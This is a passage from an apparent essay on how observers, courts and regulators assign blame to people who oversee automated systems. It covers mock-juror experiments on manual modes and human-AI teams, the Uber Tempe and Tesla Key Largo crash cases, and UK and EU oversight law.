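With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *d* = 5, the judge's risk threshold for detention is 10 per cent. A judge who has spoken to the defendant and puts the risk at 15 per cent will now order detention, although release would be better for society. The judge's own information no longer affects the decision, which defeats the purpose of having a judge review it. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a program should recommend the cautious option less often in such cases, or make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. Making no recommendation gives the judge less information but leaves them free to use their own judgement.

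A lenient recommendation, by contrast, can protect a judge who releases someone. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright argues that this is consistent with recommendations reducing judges' liability for mistakes, as well as informing them about risk.

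McLaughlin and Spiess assume that operators interpret their own information correctly. Most of the judges that Angelova and colleagues studied did not, and a penalty for overriding might have improved their decisions by making them follow the program more often. Elections provide a partial test, because public pressure also led judges to override less. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct rates changed little, so more defendants went to jail without a clear gain in safety. The judges went back to their usual release decisions soon afterwards.

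## How observers assign blame when an override existed

The penalty operators expect for a bad decision depends on how other people will judge them. Researchers study these judgements by giving people versions of a story that differ in one detail, such as whether the operator had an override.

### The manual-mode experiments

*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) studies machines with a manual mode, an option that returns control to a person. *The Illusion of Control: How Manual Mode Shifts Blame from AI to Humans* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes the experiments.

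In the first, 97 Americans chose between two fully autonomous cars that were identical except that one had a manual mode and cost 10 per cent more. Participants learned that autonomous cars drove more safely than people, arrived sooner and had less wear. Most still wanted the manual mode, whether or not they already owned a car with autonomous features.

In the next experiment, 136 Norwegians read about someone who buys a fully autonomous car in 2035. The car is safer than human drivers, but one day it swerves into traffic and hits another car, severely injuring both drivers. Half the participants learned that the car could only drive itself. The others learned that it also had a manual mode, but that the owner had chosen autonomous mode. On seven-point scales, participants rated the owner's moral responsibility, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, their own anger, and how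 liable the owner and the manufacturer were for the damage.

Participants condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They held the manufacturer more liable than the owner whether or not the car had one, but less so when it did. People who owned cars with some autonomous features, such as Teslas, responded the same way.

Arnestad and colleagues then tested scenarios from other kinds of work, again with Norwegian participants. In one, a surgical robot removing a cancerous prostate mistook a healthy artery for a tumour, and the patient died. In another, an AI radiologist classified an early tumour as healthy tissue, and that patient also died. In a third, a stock-picking program put a widow's whole fortune into one company, which declared bankruptcy hours later. In each scenario, when the system had a manual mode, participants blamed the human operator more and the manufacturer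 or hospital less, but they still held the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the operator.

The crash story does not separate having an override from choosing not to drive. Participants who read about a manual mode also read that the owner had decided against using it, while the other owner had no such decision to make on that trip, so the extra blame could be for either. The two are also hard to separate outside experiments, because anyone who has an override and doesn't use it has let the machine carry on.

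### Causes and missed alternatives

To find out why a manual mode attracts blame, Arnestad and colleagues gave 454 Americans a story in which an autonomous car injures a child. They varied whether the car had a manual mode and whether its AI was as likely as a person to make a mistake or less likely.

Arnestad and colleagues measured two beliefs that might explain the blame. Perceived causation is the belief that the person in the car caused the injury. Counterfactual thinking means imagining how things would have gone if that person had acted differently. Dinerstein illustrates the difference with a drunk driver, who caused a crash by getting behind the wheel and could have avoided it by calling an Uber. The manual mode strengthened both beliefs, and people who held them more strongly blamed the person in the car more. This held even when participants knew that the AI was safer than a human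 driver. Arnestad and colleagues suggest that people think the driver "could have done a better job in that specific moment".

Observers may be right that the owner would have avoided the crash by driving, but that can still be a poor reason for blame. Suppose that human drivers crash once in a million trips and the autonomous mode crashes once in two million, so choosing the autonomous mode halves the risk. After the autonomous mode has crashed, it is still almost certain that the owner would have got home safely by driving, because people hardly ever crash on any particular trip. But the owner could not have known beforehand which trip would go wrong, so blaming them for the crash penalises the safer choice.

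The experiment is also weaker evidence about the order in which people form these beliefs. Arnestad and colleagues measured the beliefs but did not vary them directly, so some participants may have blamed the owner first and then decided that the owner must have caused the injury. This seems to happen in an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, which Avery (2022) describes in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*. A professor and an administrative assistant each take one pen from a receptionist's desk, although only assistants are allowed to, and later the receptionist has none left. Participants tended to agree that the professor had caused the shortage and that the assistant had not.

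### Whether blame follows ability

Most accounts of moral responsibility excuse people for what they could not have prevented. Arnestad and colleagues conclude that a manual mode increases blame even when the person lacks the time or ability to use it. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) examined this directly in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* by asking participants how able the driver was.

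They recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each read one of five versions of a story about a driver called Robyn. Robyn's car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then meets a situation it cannot handle and asks Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to take over, and the car crashes. Depending on the version, Robyn has been watching the road, looking for a podcast, wondering what to have for dinner, reading the news, or daydreaming about a holiday.

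Participants understood that distraction made Robyn less able to respond. On a scale from 0 to 100, the published regression implies average ability ratings of about 75 when Robyn was attentive and 41 when Robyn was distracted. But participants held a distracted Robyn more responsible than an attentive one. Those who thought Robyn less able did not hold Robyn less responsible or shift responsibility to the car or its manufacturer, both of which they rated far less responsible than Robyn.

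Participants may have reasoned that Robyn was at fault for losing the ability to respond. Many of their comments fit this explanation, since they wrote that Robyn had chosen to use such a car and was supposed to supervise it. A drunk driver's slow reflexes are likewise no excuse. This reasoning would justify blaming Robyn more for looking for a podcast than for mind-wandering, which nobody chooses to do, but participants blamed Robyn about equally for both. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have noticed the difference, because participants gave similar reasons in both cases.

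Observers make allowances for some kinds of difficulty. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) gave 317 people stories in which either a human or an automated car made a mistake and crashed. Average blame was 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. Anyone who drives knows that some road situations are hard to handle, but fewer people know how hard it is to stay alert while a car drives itself. Of the people Beckers and colleagues recruited, 137 had never driven a partially automated car and another 64 rarely drove one.

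Observers can blame the occupants of a driverless car even when the car has no override. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments in which 2,668 people judged the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of the three could control the vehicle, which injured a pedestrian in the same way each time. Participants held both occupants of driverless cars more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. They expected these occupants to have foreseen what might happen, but did not think they had more control. An override may add to this kind of blame, since it also suggests that someone expected the machine to fail.

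### When the person and the machine both make mistakes

In many accidents the machine makes an error and the person fails to correct it. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues described cars with a main driver and a backup driver who could intervene. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In some scenarios, the main driver stayed on a safe course and the backup swerved into a pedestrian. In others, the main driver headed for a pedestrian and the backup failed to swerve away.

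When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both did, they blamed the human more than the machine. It made little difference whether the human was the main driver or the backup. The table shows the gap on a 100-point scale. For the first three studies, the scores combine blame with causal responsibility.

| Stories in which both made a mistake | Participants | Extra blame for the human |
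|---|---|---|
| Plain descriptions, first study | 786 | 16.9 points |
| Plain descriptions, second study | 382 | 17.5 points |
| A choice between killing five people and killing one | 389 | 3.6 points |
| Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 points |
| Newspaper articles, nationally representative American sample | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

The gap arose partly because participants blamed the machine less when it shared control with a person. In the second study, a machine driving alone received 76 points of blame, compared with 60 when it was the main driver with a human backup and 49 when it was the backup for a human driver. Participants in the manual-mode experiments also held the manufacturer less liable when somebody could take over.

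Awad and colleagues worry that juries will put too little pressure on carmakers to fix faulty automation. Their last study weakens that warning because the gap of 2.6 points, though unlikely to be due to chance, is too small to suggest that the average American would excuse the manufacturer. The other experiments on blame mostly recruited volunteers online, so their effects might also shrink in a more representative sample.

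Avery found a much larger gap in stories about handovers, where a machine passes control to a person before an accident. Thirty Americans eligible for jury service read 16 accident reports involving a semi-autonomous car. The reports varied in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was and how long before the accident the car had handed over control. On a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), answers averaged 12.5. The average for each accident was no higher than 28.

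Another group of 30 chose between the driver and the AI's developers, and a further 30 chose between the driver and the company that created the AI. The averages were 12.5 and 15.4, so participants were not sparing the AI merely because it is odd to blame a machine. In another test, 35 people answered separate questions about fault, causation, blame and legal liability, and their answers to all four were much the same. A test that small could have missed modest differences.

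Some of this blame was reasonable, because in certain reports the driver had been in control for half an hour or more when the accident happened. Participants also blamed drivers who had no time to react, but an average over all 16 reports does not show how much blame those drivers deserve.

Avery's second experiment compared advice from a machine with the same advice from a person. The 130 participants read about a 26-year-old Black man charged with assault and battery. An adviser rated him high risk and recommended bail of $40,000 instead of the more usual $5,000. The judge, who had to review the case and bore final responsibility, set bail at $40,000. The man could not pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped. Auditors later concluded that the decision might have involved racial bias.

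Participants divided blame between the judge and the adviser on a scale from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the adviser). The average was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was a human expert. The average for the human expert did not differ significantly from an even split. Avery suggests that people blame machines less because they do not think machines are capable of moral judgement. Participants rated the moral capacity of the judge at 63, the human expert at 50 and the AI at 18.

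Explaining why the judge's position was difficult changed these answers. Avery gave the AI version to 80 more people and told half of them about research showing that handovers put the person who takes over at a disadvantage. The average was 38.3 without this information and 49.4 with it. This suggests that people assign some of the blame because they don't know how automation affects people. But Avery told these participants outright that handovers set people up to fail, so they may have given the answers they thought the experimenter wanted. In a trial, the other side could also call an expert who disagreed.

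### In, on and out of the loop at a triage desk

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) tested the arrangements that lawyers and engineers distinguish. In its scenario, an AI triage program called Astra gives too low a priority to a patient, who then dies a preventable death. Participants rated the responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operated it, the hospital IT staff who designed it, and the hospital board that commissioned it.

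In the first experiment, 260 people each read one of three versions, in which the nurse had to authorise the decision (in the loop), could intervene in it (on the loop), or could do nothing once the program was running (out of the loop). Participants held the nurse about equally responsible in the first two versions but much less responsible in the third, a difference of more than 1.39 standard deviations. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also differed between the third version and the other two, while ratings of Astra hardly changed.

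Participants seem to have ignored the causal distinction that Baum and Laux draw between a nurse in the loop, who approves the program's decisions, and a nurse on the loop, who can veto them. They based blame on whether the nurse could have stopped the program, as did people judging cars with a manual mode. A hospital that replaces approval with a veto should therefore not expect the public to blame its nurses any less.

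*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* similarly reports that participants judged a supervisor more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, when the AI or robot was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. They judged everyone else, such as the system's makers and owners, more responsible when it was fully autonomous.

The second triage experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the arrangement met the conditions of tracking (the system responded to the reasons that matter) and tracing (somebody understood the system). When the arrangement didn't meet these conditions, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, without holding the nurse any less responsible.

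Observers can therefore blame the people who create a bad arrangement more without blaming the operator less. The shift was modest, though. Whether the conditions were met accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board, after allowing for the experiment's other factor. If ordinary observers do not excuse an operator on these grounds, anyone defending a nurse by pointing to the program's design will have to explain why the design limited what the nurse could do.

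### Blame within human-AI teams

People who work with an AI may also blame themselves more. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with 1,801 people. Participants read about a bank team that paired a human with either an AI or a colleague and made a mistake with loans. Nothing in the stories indicated which member had caused the mistake.

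Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 (entirely the other member's) to 100 (entirely that of the person in question). That person was the participant in some stories and someone else, such as an employee called Jo, in others.

| Person judged | Mistake | Paired with an AI | Paired with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Another employee | Falsified financial information | 64.6 or 65.6 | 51.4 |
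| Another employee | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| The participant | Loans too large to repay | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Jo | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| The participant | Discriminatory lending, second test | 55.6 | 45.3 |

Working with an AI raised the person's share of responsibility by 7 to 14 points, whichever of the paper's two figures for one of the averages is used. The size of the harm made no significant difference. Falsifying a client's finances produced about the same division of responsibility as a filing error that made another team work some overtime.

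Nyilasy and colleagues emphasise that people accepted this extra responsibility themselves, despite the usual tendency to deflect blame. But participants still showed that tendency in the first study, where they assigned slightly more than half the responsibility to the AI, and in the last, where they gave themselves about nine points less responsibility than they gave Jo in the same position.

The proposed explanation is that people see an AI as less free to choose what it does. In the second study, an AI partner raised the human's share by 12 points. Participants rated the human member as far more autonomous than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for about 5 of those points. Seeing the AI as less capable of thought and feeling did not explain the effect, and neither did a threat to participants' sense of their own worth. As in the manual-mode study, the researchers measured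 the proposed cause but did not vary it separately.

Using a single slider to divide blame also makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose an observer, asked about each person separately, would give an employee 60 points of blame and a colleague 40. If the colleague is replaced by an AI, the observer still gives the employee 60 but gives the AI only 20, because blaming software seems pointless. On the slider, the employee's share rises from 60% to 75%, even though the observer blames the employee no more than before. The results may therefore reflect reluctance to hold an AI responsible.

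In Joo, *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, participants judged moral transgressions that involved AI. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports that seeing the AI as having a more humanlike mind reduced blame for the company involved when participants had to divide blame between the parties, but not when they rated each party separately.

People who make real decisions may also feel differently from those who imagine them. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, used a version of the dictator game, in which someone decides how to divide money with a person who has no say. Participants decided jointly with either another human or a machine. The kind of partner made no detectable difference to how responsible or guilty they felt. This is a reason not to assume that employees would blame themselves as participants in the loan studies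 did, though it does not refute those studies, because dividing money selfishly is different from making a mistake at work.

### Why some studies find less blame for people

Several experiments seem to contradict these results. In Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), *Intelligence brings responsibility*, 746 people read about a driver with an AI assistant that gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either active or switched off. When the story ended in a crash, participants rated the driver's responsibility 28 points lower on a 200-point scale if the assistant had been active, and the assistant's 47 points higher. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant.

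Participants held the driver and the active AI assistant about equally responsible when the driver avoided a crash, but put most of the blame on the driver when the driver failed to avoid one.

Longin and colleagues ran a follow-up with 194 people and a warning system that did not use AI. They report no significant effect on the driver's responsibility rating and conclude that the earlier effect depended on AI. But the average rating still fell by 17 points when this system was active. Given the margins of error, that fall could have been as large as the one with AI. Observers may hold drivers less responsible whenever a device is supposed to help them, whether or not it uses AI.

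Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for the same mistakes, although their second study was inconclusive for simple situations. A later experiment with 2,647 participants, whose researchers included Awad and Lagnado, also found more blame for automated cars in some accident descriptions. In both of Franklin and colleagues' studies, each car had only one driver, so a machine that was driving had nobody to share the blame with. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed a machine less when it shared control with a person.

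The studies therefore make different comparisons, and most of their results can be true together.

| What the experiment compared | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A person with an override and one without | Arnestad and colleagues | More blame for the person with an override |
| A person and a machine that both made a mistake | Awad and colleagues | More blame for the person |
| A person paired with an AI and one paired with a colleague | Nyilasy and colleagues | A larger share for the person paired with an AI |
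| A driver with an active assistant and one with an inactive assistant | Longin and colleagues | Less responsibility for the driver with an active assistant |
| A machine driving alone and a person driving alone | Franklin and colleagues | More blame for the machine |

Blame also depends on the relationship between the person and the machine. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham studied accidents in which a human and a machine acted independently and neither supervised the other. Across three studies with 628 people, participants blamed whichever had broken the rules, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. People may therefore have no general bias against humans, but they seem to expect more of someone whose job is to correct the machine.

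Nearly all these experiments used vignettes, short invented stories that participants judged on a scale. A vignette can isolate the effect of an override, but it also draws attention to the override. Someone who reads four sentences about a crash, one of which mentions a manual mode, may assume that the manual mode is important. A newspaper reader might never learn that it existed, or might focus on a photograph of the victim instead.

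Real cases also involve rumours and arguments. Awad and colleagues describe a rumour that the driver in a fatal 2016 Tesla crash had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence for it. Jurors hear witnesses, receive legal instructions and discuss the case, and their verdict has consequences. The experiments are therefore better evidence that an override can attract blame than of how much blame a real operator would receive.

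### Measuring how much the operator contributed

Saying that observers blame operators too much requires some standard for the right amount. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose one for causal responsibility, the operator's actual contribution to what happens. Their measure is the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the automation's part is known. If *Z* is the outcome and *Y* is everything the automation contributes, then

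causal responsibility = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

*H* is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event with a certain result has an entropy of 0. *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* for someone who knows nothing about the case, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once they know what the automation did.

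Suppose a triage program marks half of all patients as urgent, and the nurse changes the same share of its urgent and non-urgent suggestions. Half the patients are still classified as urgent, so the entropy of the final classification, *H*(*Z*), is 1 bit. The nurse's causal responsibility then depends only on how often they change a suggestion.

| Suggestions the nurse changes | Nurse's causal responsibility |
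|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |

A nurse who approves all of the program's suggestions has no causal responsibility on this measure, because the suggestions already determine the result. As the nurse changes more of them, the score rises quickly at first, since even occasional changes make the outcome much harder to predict. Using the full model, Douer and Meyer find that a person's share of responsibility is often low even when they perform major functions. They conclude that a general policy of keeping humans in the loop is a poor indication of how much those humans contribute.

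The measure describes how much influence a person has, not how well they decide. The nurse in the last row scores 100 per cent although their choices could as well be random, while a careful nurse who checks every suggestion and rightly agrees with all of them scores zero. The model also assumes that the system's behaviour stays stable over time and that the analyst knows how both the person and the automation behave. It ignores timing, although drivers often fail to avoid a crash because they have too little time to react.

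An older measure gives a very different result for a single case. It sets a person's responsibility at 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to what others did, that would make the person's action decisive. If a panel of three decides by majority and votes unanimously, each member scores 1/2, because one colleague would have to switch sides before that member's vote could decide the result. A nurse whose approval is required scores 1 for every ranking, because refusing would have stopped it. Douer and Meyer object that this measure applies to one known set of past actions, while designers need to know how much a person will contribute on average across future cases.

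The two measures help explain why observers and engineers can disagree about the same operator. Someone reading about one death sees that the nurse could have prevented it by refusing approval, while an engineer reviewing a year of records may see that the nurse's approval almost never changed anything. If a car always hands over control too late for the driver to affect the result, the driver's causal responsibility is zero on Douer and Meyer's measure, yet participants in the handover experiments put most of the blame on the driver.

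The observers may still be right despite that mismatch. Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from role responsibility, which covers the duties that come with a job. A driver who agreed to watch the road can fail in that duty even when watching would have made no difference. That failure justifies criticizing the driver for not watching, but not necessarily blaming them for the injury.

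*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) also compared operators with observers, in a laboratory experiment with a real automated system. In each pair of participants, one made decisions with the system's help while the other watched. The two gave broadly similar assessments of the operator's responsibility. However, operators tended to attribute bad outcomes more to the system than to their own limitations, and observers gave too little weight to the system's capabilities when they judged the operator. A manager who makes the observers' mistake may blame an employee for following a system that the employee was right to trust.

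## What courts and regulators demand of the person in charge

Courts and legislatures also decide how far to blame an operator, but they have to follow legal rules, and their decisions can take away people's money or liberty. If moral crumple zones are common, we would expect legal penalties to fall mainly on operators even when companies share the fault. The evidence from two American crashes is mixed. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver after one crash, but after the other, a jury ordered the carmaker to pay most of the damages even though it put most of the fault on the driver.

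### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal investigators' report, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced Vasquez.

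| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay out of its path | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still out of its path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
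| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back from braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Still travelling at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

Whenever the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car gave Vasquez no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, and by then it was too late. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

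*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the case, raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. The alert came when the car was about four metres from Herzberg, too late for anyone to use it. But Vasquez was supposed to be watching the road, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time to avoid her.

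Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and phone records showed she was streaming a television programme throughout. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers said the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on a second phone.

The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent it. Five months before the crash, the company had started sending out its cars with one employee instead of two. That employee now also had to record unusual events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road. Supervisors rarely checked footage from the driver-facing cameras, and Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager.

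The investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. The agency's finding of probable cause does not assign blame or legal liability.

Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the case, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but did not explain why. Her office, which had taken the case because the local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, then returned it to them. In September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".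 Her lawyer replied that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car.

Criminal punishment therefore fell entirely on the operator, although investigators had found serious failings at the company. This fits Elish's theory, but Vasquez was not blameless. Unlike a driver who receives control too late, she would have had time to prevent the crash if she had been watching. Uber faced consequences outside the criminal courts, settling with Herzberg's family and closing its Arizona testing programme (Fortune, 2019).

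When Uber resumed testing elsewhere nine months after the fatal crash, it put two employees in each car, added cameras that alerted drivers who looked away, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It could have taken at least some of these precautions before the crash.

### The Tesla verdict in Florida

The Florida case began with a crash in Key Largo on 25 April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His Model S ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

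Tesla argued before trial that McGee alone had caused the collision. Tesla also said, according to Quimbee, that the manual and on-screen messages told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to override Autopilot at any time. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla.

Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts the total compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed its own share, about $43 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists that share as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla therefore owed about three-quarters of the total award, although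 it bore a third of the fault.

The division of fault resembles the results of the mock-juror experiments, in which people mostly blamed the driver. The damages show that a manufacturer can be liable even when the driver failed to use an override.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber objects to a legal duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry.

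The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, argues that Tesla should pay no punitive damages because Autopilot met industry standards, Tesla had tried to reduce misuse, and the jury had found the driver mainly at fault. It says any punitive award should be no larger than the compensation, which would reduce the award to about $43 million. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $128 million.

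One large verdict is a poor guide to how such cases usually end. Tesla won two jury trials over Autopilot crashes in California in 2023, one of them involving a death, and has settled other cases before a jury could decide them. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) describes a confidential settlement over a 2023 crash that killed a Model S driver. The judge had ruled that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading" and allowed claims of misrepresentation to go to trial. Tesla may have expected to lose some of the cases it settled this way, but outsiders can't tell how much fault it accepted.

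A driver can also override a car's automation by mistake. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a driver in Texas overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down before the car hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Such a finding can shift attention from the automation to the driver, but it does not show whether the driver meant to take control.

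### Britain's immunity for the person in the driving seat

In Tempe and Key Largo, a person had to watch the road while the automation drove. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 removes that duty for cars the government authorises as self-driving. To qualify, a car must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in case they need to intervene. A company must take responsibility for how the car drives, and regulators can fine that company or withdraw the authorisation.

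The Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge". If the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence. They must still be fit to drive, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

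The car can issue a "transition demand" for the user-in-charge to take over. The user must be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to prepare and take control. Until that time runs out, the car must keep driving safely and legally, and the user keeps the immunity. If the user does not respond, they can lose the immunity, but the car must still be able to deal with the situation, for instance by stopping.

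The Act does not fix this period in seconds. International rules for automated lane-keeping generally require a car to allow at least ten seconds before it begins an emergency stop. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, the slowest driver took 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. Some drivers could therefore be liable for being slow even if the period is long enough for most.

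The immunity would not have protected Vasquez or McGee, because Uber's test car and Tesla's Autopilot both relied on a person to monitor the road and so would not have qualified as self-driving. Under the Act, drivers remain responsible when they have to supervise the system, a task that people do badly. The Act does allow the government to restrict marketing terms that could make drivers mistake a system that needs supervision for a self-driving one.

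Other laws keep more responsibility with the operator. American aviation rules make the pilot in command responsible even while the autopilot is flying. Germany takes an intermediate position for highly automated cars. Drivers may turn their attention away from the road, but must take over when the car alerts them to do so or when circumstances make it obvious that it can no longer drive properly. A driver who misses an obvious problem can therefore be at fault even if the car gave no alert.

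Keeping one person responsible throughout avoids arguments about who was in control at a given moment. The British approach needs reliable records of when the car was driving itself and when it signalled for a person to take over, but it gives manufacturers a reason to build cars that can drive safely when nobody is watching. The government said in June 2025 that it planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, so the Act's effect on blame is still untested.

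### European rules on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to override it, understand its limits and interpret its output. It also explicitly requires providers to enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. The EU has postponed these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hospital triage and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

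Awareness of automation bias will probably prevent only some errors. In Skitka's flight simulator, learning about the bias reduced commission errors (following wrong automated advice) but not omission errors (missing problems the automation didn't flag). Article 14 also generally requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. Adding a second person did not help in Skitka's simulator, though that person also had other work to do.

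Article 14 mainly governs what a system must allow people to do, and sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. By contrast, Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A triage program with clear instructions and an override button could satisfy much of Article 14 even if the nurses who use it rarely notice its mistakes.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

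Under guidance from European data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign every decision. The employee's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left without legal protection, because the bank did not know how the score worked and the agency did not grant or refuse loans.

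The ruling prevents a company from avoiding Article 22 by leaving the last step to someone else. But the court did not say how often a bank must follow a score before the bank "draws strongly" on it. Frequent agreement with the score would not alone prove strong reliance. A better test would be whether the bank considered other information and whether that information could have changed the result.

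In the UK, a 2025 law treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in September 2026 that a person's mere presence is not enough, and it wants reviewers to be informed and independent. Crick explains that the system's output should not simply shape the reviewers' view. This standard is demanding, since wrong ratings in the mock trials by Agudo and colleagues influenced even people who had read all the evidence.

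The committee's report advises the government but does not change the law. Crick also points out that people may not know that AI influenced a decision about them, which makes the decision hard to challenge.

### A denial every 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx, which flagged claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnoses Cigna would pay for. According to former employees, doctors then rejected the claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

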